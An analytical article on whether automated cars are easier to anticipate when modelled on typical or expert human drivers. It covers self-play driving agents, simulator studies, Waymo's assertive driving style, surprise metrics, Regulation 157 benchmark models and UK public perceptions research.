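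The researchers also used reactive simulated cars, which follow their lane and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with reactive cars. With three hours of data, the rate with reactive cars was 3.6%, only slightly below the 3.8% with none. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their method also outperforms the full-data imitator in these scenes, but with replayed traffic the imitator's rate was 2.7%, within the 2.1–2.8% range of their own best agents.

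Reactive traffic is a better test in principle, because the simulated cars can brake to make up for the agent's inconsiderate driving, as a person might. However, these cars follow simple rules, and Scarì and colleagues warn that such rules misrepresent human drivers. A rule that only maintains a safe gap also makes no predictions about the agent, so it can't show whether the agent would violate a human driver's expectations.

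### Who drove the recording car?

The human examples in these experiments don't come from a cross-section of motorists, so the results don't clearly support typical driving. Both the 2024 study and spiced self-play used examples only from the vehicle that carried the sensors, mainly because a car's data on its own position is more accurate than its estimates of where other vehicles are. In the 2024 study, clones trained on the recording car also drove better than clones trained on other vehicles. Cornelisse and colleagues add that they had no guarantee of how well the people in the surrounding vehicles drove.

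They also write that an "expert driver" drove the recording car by hand, citing the paper that introduced the dataset. If the car had been driving itself, the human data would have been partly a copy of Waymo's software. The car apparently didn't belong to an ordinary commuter. Here too, "expert" may mean only the person the program copies, and the researchers don't compare these drivers with other motorists. If it means a trained professional, the reference human in spiced self-play is closer to an expert than to a typical driver.

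Under that reading, the replay results show that an agent kept close to professional driving can fit into mostly ordinary traffic. They don't show that it fits better than one kept close to ordinary driving, since the test favours agents that resemble the recording driver. Chang and colleagues' reference model may be nearer to typical behaviour, since Cornelisse and colleagues report that the published version of such a model learned from all the road users in each scene. But the two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the reference human.

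The finished agents also differ a lot from the drivers they started from. The clone trained on 30 minutes of driving completed only 37% of its trips without fault, while the agent that used it as an anchor completed 97%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky likewise found that self-play corrected many of the bad actions in the recordings. The agents seem to pick up broad habits from the human data, such as speed and following distance, without copying any particular driver.

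### People driving among automated cars

Simulators with human drivers can measure things that replayed traffic can't. Scarì and colleagues put 20 people in virtual-reality headsets, in pairs, with steering wheels and pedals. One car approached on a motorway lane and the other on a slip road that joined it. Each person drove 40 trials after practising. In half of the trials, the other car was controlled by a modified version of the 2016 planner by Sadigh and others, which chooses its actions by predicting people's reactions. The participants believed that they only met each other, but the cars had different colours.

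Collisions occurred in about 1% of trials between two people and 3% of trials with the automated car, a difference that was not significant. The automated car seemed roughly as good as a human driver when measured by collisions and by who went first. But people spent significantly more time looking at it, whichever lane they were in. They also less often reported feeling safe at the end of the manoeuvre.

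Some participants found a car hard to predict even though it predicted their reactions. Thirteen of the 20 said that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as hard to read. One complained of "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and another said that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

This is modest evidence that ordinary drivers are easier to read than an optimising planner, though the result may apply only to this planner. The researchers had to adjust its reward weights for the new scenario, and poor tuning could explain the abrupt speed changes. The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on the other car. The questionnaire also drew attention to the colours. Participants didn't have to predict the other car's next move, and long looks can indicate worry as well as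 uncertainty. The study didn't test an expert driver or any of the agents kept close to human driving.

People adapted to the automated cars in opposite ways. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front, and seven became more cautious. One participant used the colour as a warning and overtook the car so that its speed changes wouldn't matter. This person had learned to expect erratic driving, which helps to avoid an accident but not to predict the car's next move.

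Scarì and colleagues report that most other studies of how drivers respond to automated cars have used cars that follow a fixed programme. They also cite simulator and field experiments in which drivers tended to follow automated cars more closely or accept smaller gaps, often because they assumed the cars were predictable. The participants in their own study couldn't assume this, since they didn't know that any of the cars were automated. A driver who recognises an automated car might pull out in front of it, expecting it to brake at once. An agent that copied ordinary human reactions might then brake too late.

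## Automated cars on public roads and the driver the law compares them with

Unlike the replayed cars in a simulator, the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who share San Francisco's streets with driverless taxis can react to them. Residents have told regulators and reporters which of the taxis' behaviours they find hard to anticipate. These accounts are anecdotal, but they come from people who have driven behind an automated car or crossed the road in front of one.

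### Complaints about driverless taxis

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. The comments were about companies' plans to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Most of the commenters seem to have encountered the cars in traffic rather than as passengers.

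One commenter complained of erratic manoeuvres that were "not in line with how a human driver would typically behave", and said human drivers found the cars hard to anticipate. Others described cars that stopped for no apparent reason in the middle of a road or junction, or that signalled one way and went the other. Some cars stopped far short of the line, then repeatedly started and stopped. One commenter wrote that the sudden stops made other vehicles move more erratically too.

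The first complaint is very close to the claim that typical behaviour is easier to anticipate. But most of the others are about things that no good driver does either. A car that signals left and turns right would surprise people whether its designers had modelled it on average drivers or driving instructors.

Nordhoff also counted how often each theme came up, but the counts are too crude to show how common these complaints were. A sentence counted towards a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. The keywords for unpredictability include "unsafe" and "crash", so a sentence could count without mentioning anything unexpected. Even so, only 26 of the 2,283 sentences counted towards that theme. The count for illegal driving was zero, although Nordhoff quotes several people who complained about it. People who write to a regulator about a new technology also tend to have strong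 opinions about it.

Another theme, found in 76 sentences, was that the cars have no driver to make eye contact or wave someone across. This limits what a car can gain by imitating human driving, because even if it moved exactly like a typical driver's car, a pedestrian would have fewer clues about what it would do.

### "Confidently assertive" driving

Two years later, residents said the cars drove quite differently. According to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo's taxis used to drive more politely than anyone else on the road, and waited if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car. By late 2025, they were setting off the moment a light turned green, and one regular passenger said they passed closer to other cars than a human driver would.

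Waymo had deliberately made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager, told Bindley that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said it needed this to expand in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck that is blocking the lane, as human drivers do, although the rules forbid it.

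Another manager, David Margines, adds that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," because such a driver blends in and does what people expect other humans on the road to do (Highways News, *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, relaying an interview with the *San Francisco Chronicle*). Waymo had thought it might have to choose between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time, but Margines says it did not have to.

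This is a company's claim about its own product, and Margines gives no measurements to support it. The claim is plausible for a car that used to hesitate. If two cars reach a junction together and one waits for no obvious reason, the other driver has to work out whether it is giving way or has broken down. But "assertive" covers several kinds of behaviour, including setting off promptly when it is your turn, which follows a convention everyone shares, and squeezing past other cars more closely than people do, which does not.

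Some residents found the new style harder to anticipate. Marc Schreiber was still on a pedestrian crossing when a Waymo began to accelerate, just after he had passed in front of it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos when they changed lanes at the same moment, in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. In San Bruno, near San Francisco, two police officers pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because California law didn't yet allow police to cite a car without a driver, although Bindley reports that this was about to change. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but said the cars are designed to follow the rules of the road.

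Some of the surprise may have come from the change itself. A fleet that drives in one style should be easy to predict, because what people learn about one car applies to the others. San Franciscans had learned that a Waymo would yield. After the software changed, a pedestrian who relied on this could be worse off than a visitor who had never seen one.

### Data that would test the company's claim

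Waymo reports that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers. This figure doesn't show whether other people can anticipate the cars, because an automated car may avoid crashes partly by responding well to people it has surprised.

It would be more useful to know how often other vehicles hit automated cars from behind, since the driver behind has to anticipate the car's braking. But these collisions can make up a large share of an automated car's crashes simply because it has few crashes of other kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that human-driven cars have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them, while automated cars have four and are hit from behind in two. The share is higher for automated cars (50% compared with 30%), even though other vehicles hit them from behind less often. A fair comparison would therefore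 use the number of these collisions per mile for automated and human-driven cars on the same roads.

Even if the rate fell after Waymo made its cars more assertive, this wouldn't prove Margines right. A car that hesitates less also stops less, so the driver behind has fewer chances to hit it, whether or not they can tell when it will stop. Collisions per stop would be better evidence, as would how often the driver behind had to brake hard.

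Waymo's researchers have proposed a more direct measure. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) use a model trained on real traffic to predict where each road user will be a moment later, then compare the prediction with what happens. The simplest score is −log P, used earlier for the kitchen, where P is the probability the model gave to the outcome.

They point out two problems with this score. It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, whereas people in an earlier study didn't report surprise in that case. It also depends on how finely the model divides up the road. If each possible position covers half the distance, its probability roughly halves and the score rises by one bit, although the car has done nothing different. Their alternative, called Residual Information, avoids both problems:

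residual information = log₂ [P(most likely outcome) ÷ P(actual outcome)]

In the imaginary kitchen, the agent that always fetches a plate now scores zero from the start, and the one that draws its actions from the population scores 0.49 bits on average instead of 1.49.

However, this score can miss uncertainty that matters to a partner. If a car turns left half the time and right the other half, and other drivers know this, its Residual Information is always zero, even though they can't tell which way it will turn. Residual Information measures how badly a car violates expectations, so −log P is a better measure of how much others could foresee.

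Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also propose a measure called Antithesis, which compares an earlier and a later prediction about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely before and have become more likely. When a car brakes hard, its predicted position changes sooner than its actual position does, so Antithesis can detect the surprise early. The measure excludes information that only shows which of several plausible outcomes will happen. If a car on a motorway has its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Both are plausible, so neither would count as surprising.

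The researchers demonstrated these measures on two events that other vehicles caused and Waymo's cars recorded, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. But they also suggest using the measures to evaluate automated driving, so Waymo could compare its cars' scores from before and after the cars became more assertive.

A low score would show that the cars move like the traffic the model learned from, but not what people expect from a car they recognise as a Waymo. To find that out, researchers could show people videos of both versions of the Waymo and of human-driven cars in the same situations, pause each video, and ask them what the car will do next.

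### The two drivers in Regulation 157

Several regulators have chosen to compare automated cars with an imaginary human driver who is "competent and careful". They chose this standard over typical driving because typical drivers sometimes speed or look at their phones, and over a demand that cars never crash because some crashes are unavoidable.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) uses this standard in Regulation 157, which a car with an automated lane-keeping system must meet before it can use the system on motorways in Europe. The regulation describes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver to help decide which crashes such a driver could prevent. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane suddenly moves in front.

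The first model uses fixed thresholds. It begins to react when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. There is then a delay of 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts, and the model brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, but like the first, it cannot steer to avoid a collision.

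Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each reconstruction, they removed the human driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until one of the models took over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

| | Fixed-threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s², or up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |
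| Timing compared with the human drivers | Later in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked | Earlier in 28 of 38 events |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed three times in situations where the real drivers hadn't, each time when the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model always brakes 1.15 seconds after it starts to react, however fast the other car is moving. Suppose that the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car 1.8 metres wide. The side of the other car is then about 0.48 metres from the lane marking when the model starts to react. By the time the model brakes, the car will be about 0.1 metres over the line if it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres over at 1.5 metres per second. A person would presumably notice the faster movement and brake sooner.

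The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but seems too cautious. In five events, it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one of the 38 it braked for a car still two lanes away. In earlier research with recordings of everyday motorway driving, it often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

The human drivers in this test were probably not especially careful. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the way they selected events may have favoured drivers of average or below-average safety. This makes the first model look worse, because a careful driver should react at least as early as these people did. It also means the second model isn't wrong merely because it brakes earlier than they did. Its response to small movements that seem to pose no threat is stronger evidence against it.

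Olleja and colleagues worry mainly about approval. If the imaginary driver reacts too slowly, regulators may approve a dangerous car. If it brakes at every wobble of a nearby car, they may classify a crash as preventable when no real driver could have prevented it. The second model also shows how caution can conflict with predictability. Someone driving behind it would see it brake for a car that seemed to be staying in its lane, and would not know why.

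The two models are only meant to help decide which crashes are preventable, not to control a car in everyday traffic. The regulation doesn't require automated cars to drive like either one, so two cars could avoid all the same crashes and still drive very differently the rest of the time.

A proposed amendment to UN guidance on automated driving, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would leave more of the choice to manufacturers. They would have to make their cars at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and explain how they had applied this idea, including any national differences. They could use a model of such a driver, examine the car's behaviour, or combine several methods, and no method would be presumed better than the others. This would make it easier to replace a poor model, but two manufacturers could claim to meet the same standard while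 assuming very different drivers.

### Waymo's Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo introduced its own candidate for the comparison driver, the Reference Driver (ReD). It developed ReD with researchers at Delft University of Technology and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes (Waymo, 2026). An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represented an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the danger. NIEON focused on when such a driver would react, while ReD also models how the driver chooses between braking and steering and how they can change their plan as the situation develops.

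The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), uses a theory from neuroscience called active inference, according to which living things act to minimise surprise. "Surprise" here covers what a driver wants as well as what they predict. The simulated driver "expects" to make progress, stay in its lane and not crash, so a likely crash counts as a surprise that it must act to avoid.

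The model sees other cars roughly as a person does. It can't read off their exact speed, and has to estimate it from how large they look and how fast that size changes, which researchers call looming. For a car of width W straight ahead at distance d,

apparent size ≈ W ÷ d

looming ≈ W × closing speed ÷ d²

At three times the distance, the same closing speed produces a ninth of the looming. The model detects looming only above a certain threshold, so it takes longer to register that a distant car is braking.

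The model then simulates many paths that the other car might take. If it weighted every physically possible path equally, it would treat any car in the next lane as a threat and drive far too timidly. Schumann and colleagues therefore added a traffic-norm term, which favours paths where the other car stays in its lane or gives way when it should. If that car starts to break the rules, the model no longer assumes that it will obey them again.

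In the model, surprise builds up while the current plan looks bad. When it reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and picks one. In one simulation, the simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond after the car in front began to brake. It took 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 seconds to decide to brake and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the pedal.

The researchers adjusted this model's settings by hand until it matched human behaviour in two situations, whereas the agents in the last section learned by self-play with a pull towards recorded driving. In one situation, the car in front brakes suddenly. In the other, which people had faced in a British driving simulator, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The researchers then tested the model, with the same settings, on a third situation from a Canadian simulator, where a car turns right into the driver's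 path without giving way.

The model also matched people fairly well there. Median reaction times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds, and both the model and the participants avoided most crashes when the other car started from a standstill but often crashed when it arrived without stopping. Each version had only 26 human responses, and the model's reaction times varied less than people's because it represents a single driver. Still, it matched new data without further adjustment, which is a much harder test than the Regulation 157 models appear to have passed.

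The model also reproduced people's failures. In one version of the British test, the oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle. Most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of simulations. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%.

Waymo calls the model a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, but the tests compared it with people in simulator studies who were not chosen for careful driving. The results show that it reacts much like an attentive ordinary person in an emergency. That may be a sensible definition of careful and competent, since no amount of care lets a human driver consider ten times as many plans. But the definition is a choice about what the law should demand, which the model's fit to human data can't settle.

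Waymo also helped build the benchmark it uses to judge its own cars. *Nature Communications* has published the research, and Waymo has released the code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the model. They will need to test it outside English-speaking countries, because it assumes particular driving habits and traffic rules. For example, Europe and North America have different rules about turning right at a red light.

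### What drivers expect of other drivers

The traffic-norm term is the part of the model most relevant to predictability, because it represents what a driver expects of others. When Schumann and colleagues removed it in the Canadian test, the model reacted faster than people and avoided nearly every crash. This suggests that the participants reacted late because they trusted the other car to give way.

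If so, a car that follows the rules is easier to anticipate, because people already expect it to follow them. But giving way at a red light is also what most drivers do, so the test can't show whether participants relied on the rules or on how drivers usually behave.

Typical and expert driving differ at a quiet stop sign. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she rolls through such signs when it is safe. She doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely when nobody is around, but she also doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk of rolling through. Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop completely.

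Suppose that 70% of drivers roll through a particular stop sign and 30% stop, and that the driver behind knows this. A car that rolls through causes 0.5 bits of surprise, and one that stops causes 1.7 bits. The lawful car is therefore harder to anticipate at this sign, at least for a driver who doesn't recognise it. A driver who sees that it is a Waymo, and knows that Waymos always stop, won't be surprised. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb may not expect what the driver behind expects, and would probably much prefer the car to stop.

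The tests don't show how easy the model would be to anticipate, because the other cars followed their own paths without reacting to it, as replayed traffic does. Schumann and colleagues list this among the main limitations.

### What the British public takes the phrase to mean

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a similar standard into law. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. To find out how people understand the phrase, the government commissioned the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Eighty-four people took part in six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups.

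The participants disagreed about how high the standard is. Most of the drivers thought the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One participant put the share at 50%, while others thought "careful and competent" should mean the top 5%. A driving instructor proposed an experienced driving instructor as the benchmark, and another participant suggested the advanced driving test.

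The share of those surveyed who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The organisers had shown participants a chart that placed a careful and competent driver well above the average one, and participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The increase therefore doesn't show that people find the phrase clear. The study recommends criteria that equate the phrase with "only the standard of the very best drivers".

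That would bring the standard close to expert driving, and further from a model that reproduces simulator participants' crashes. The same phrase could therefore mean an attentive ordinary driver in a manufacturer's safety case and one of the country's best drivers in government guidance. Participants might not want manufacturers to choose between them, since they rejected the idea of companies "marking their own homework".

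The study's summary also lists "predictable" among the traits that drivers in all three places associated with a careful and competent driver, although the detailed lists include the word only for Stirling. Drivers in Leicester wanted a careful driver to be polite, but not so polite as to confuse others. Drivers in rural Norfolk said an automated car shouldn't be so cautious that it frustrates people. These comments fit Waymo's argument for assertive driving better than the objections of its critics.

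But the groups wanted different things from an automated car. The rural drivers wanted it to cross road markings where necessary for safety, while the rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly. Some non-drivers in Stirling wanted it to drive more slowly than people do, because they thought it might be unpredictable. A few participants wanted it to drive in an obviously automated way, so that others could tell it apart from a human driver. The workshops suggest that no single driving style would match everyone's expectations, though they weren't a representative survey and don't show how common these views are.

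### Is a safer driver easier to anticipate?

Some habits that make a driver safe should also make them easier to predict. An attentive driver notices a queue early and slows down gradually, so the driver behind can see what is happening. A distracted driver may brake at the last moment or drift out of the lane, and nobody else can tell when their attention will lapse. In the earlier formula, attention reduces the driver's own randomness. Signalling and giving way also help, because people already expect them.

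Other safe habits may surprise people. A careful driver may slow down for a child whom the driver behind can't see, or stop completely where most people don't. An automated car has more chances to act in such ways because it can detect things in every direction at once and react faster than a person. Participants in the British workshops expected automated cars to use these advantages. When such a car responds to something nobody else has noticed, it may prevent an accident but puzzle the people around it.

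Safe drivers can also make surprises less dangerous. If a car keeps a long distance from the one in front, it can brake more gently, and the driver behind has more time to respond even if they didn't expect it to brake. The car would then have a better crash record without being easier to predict.

The British study recommends that the safety principles describe how an automated car should behave, and not rely on accident figures alone. One group of participants said that a car should help other road users feel that it will behave as they expect, which is close to asking for predictability. A regulator could test whether a car behaves as others expect by using the surprise measures that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose, as long as it also checked those measures against the forecasts of real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A crash simulation with ReD or either of the Regulation 157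 models can't test this, because it checks only whether the car avoids the collision.
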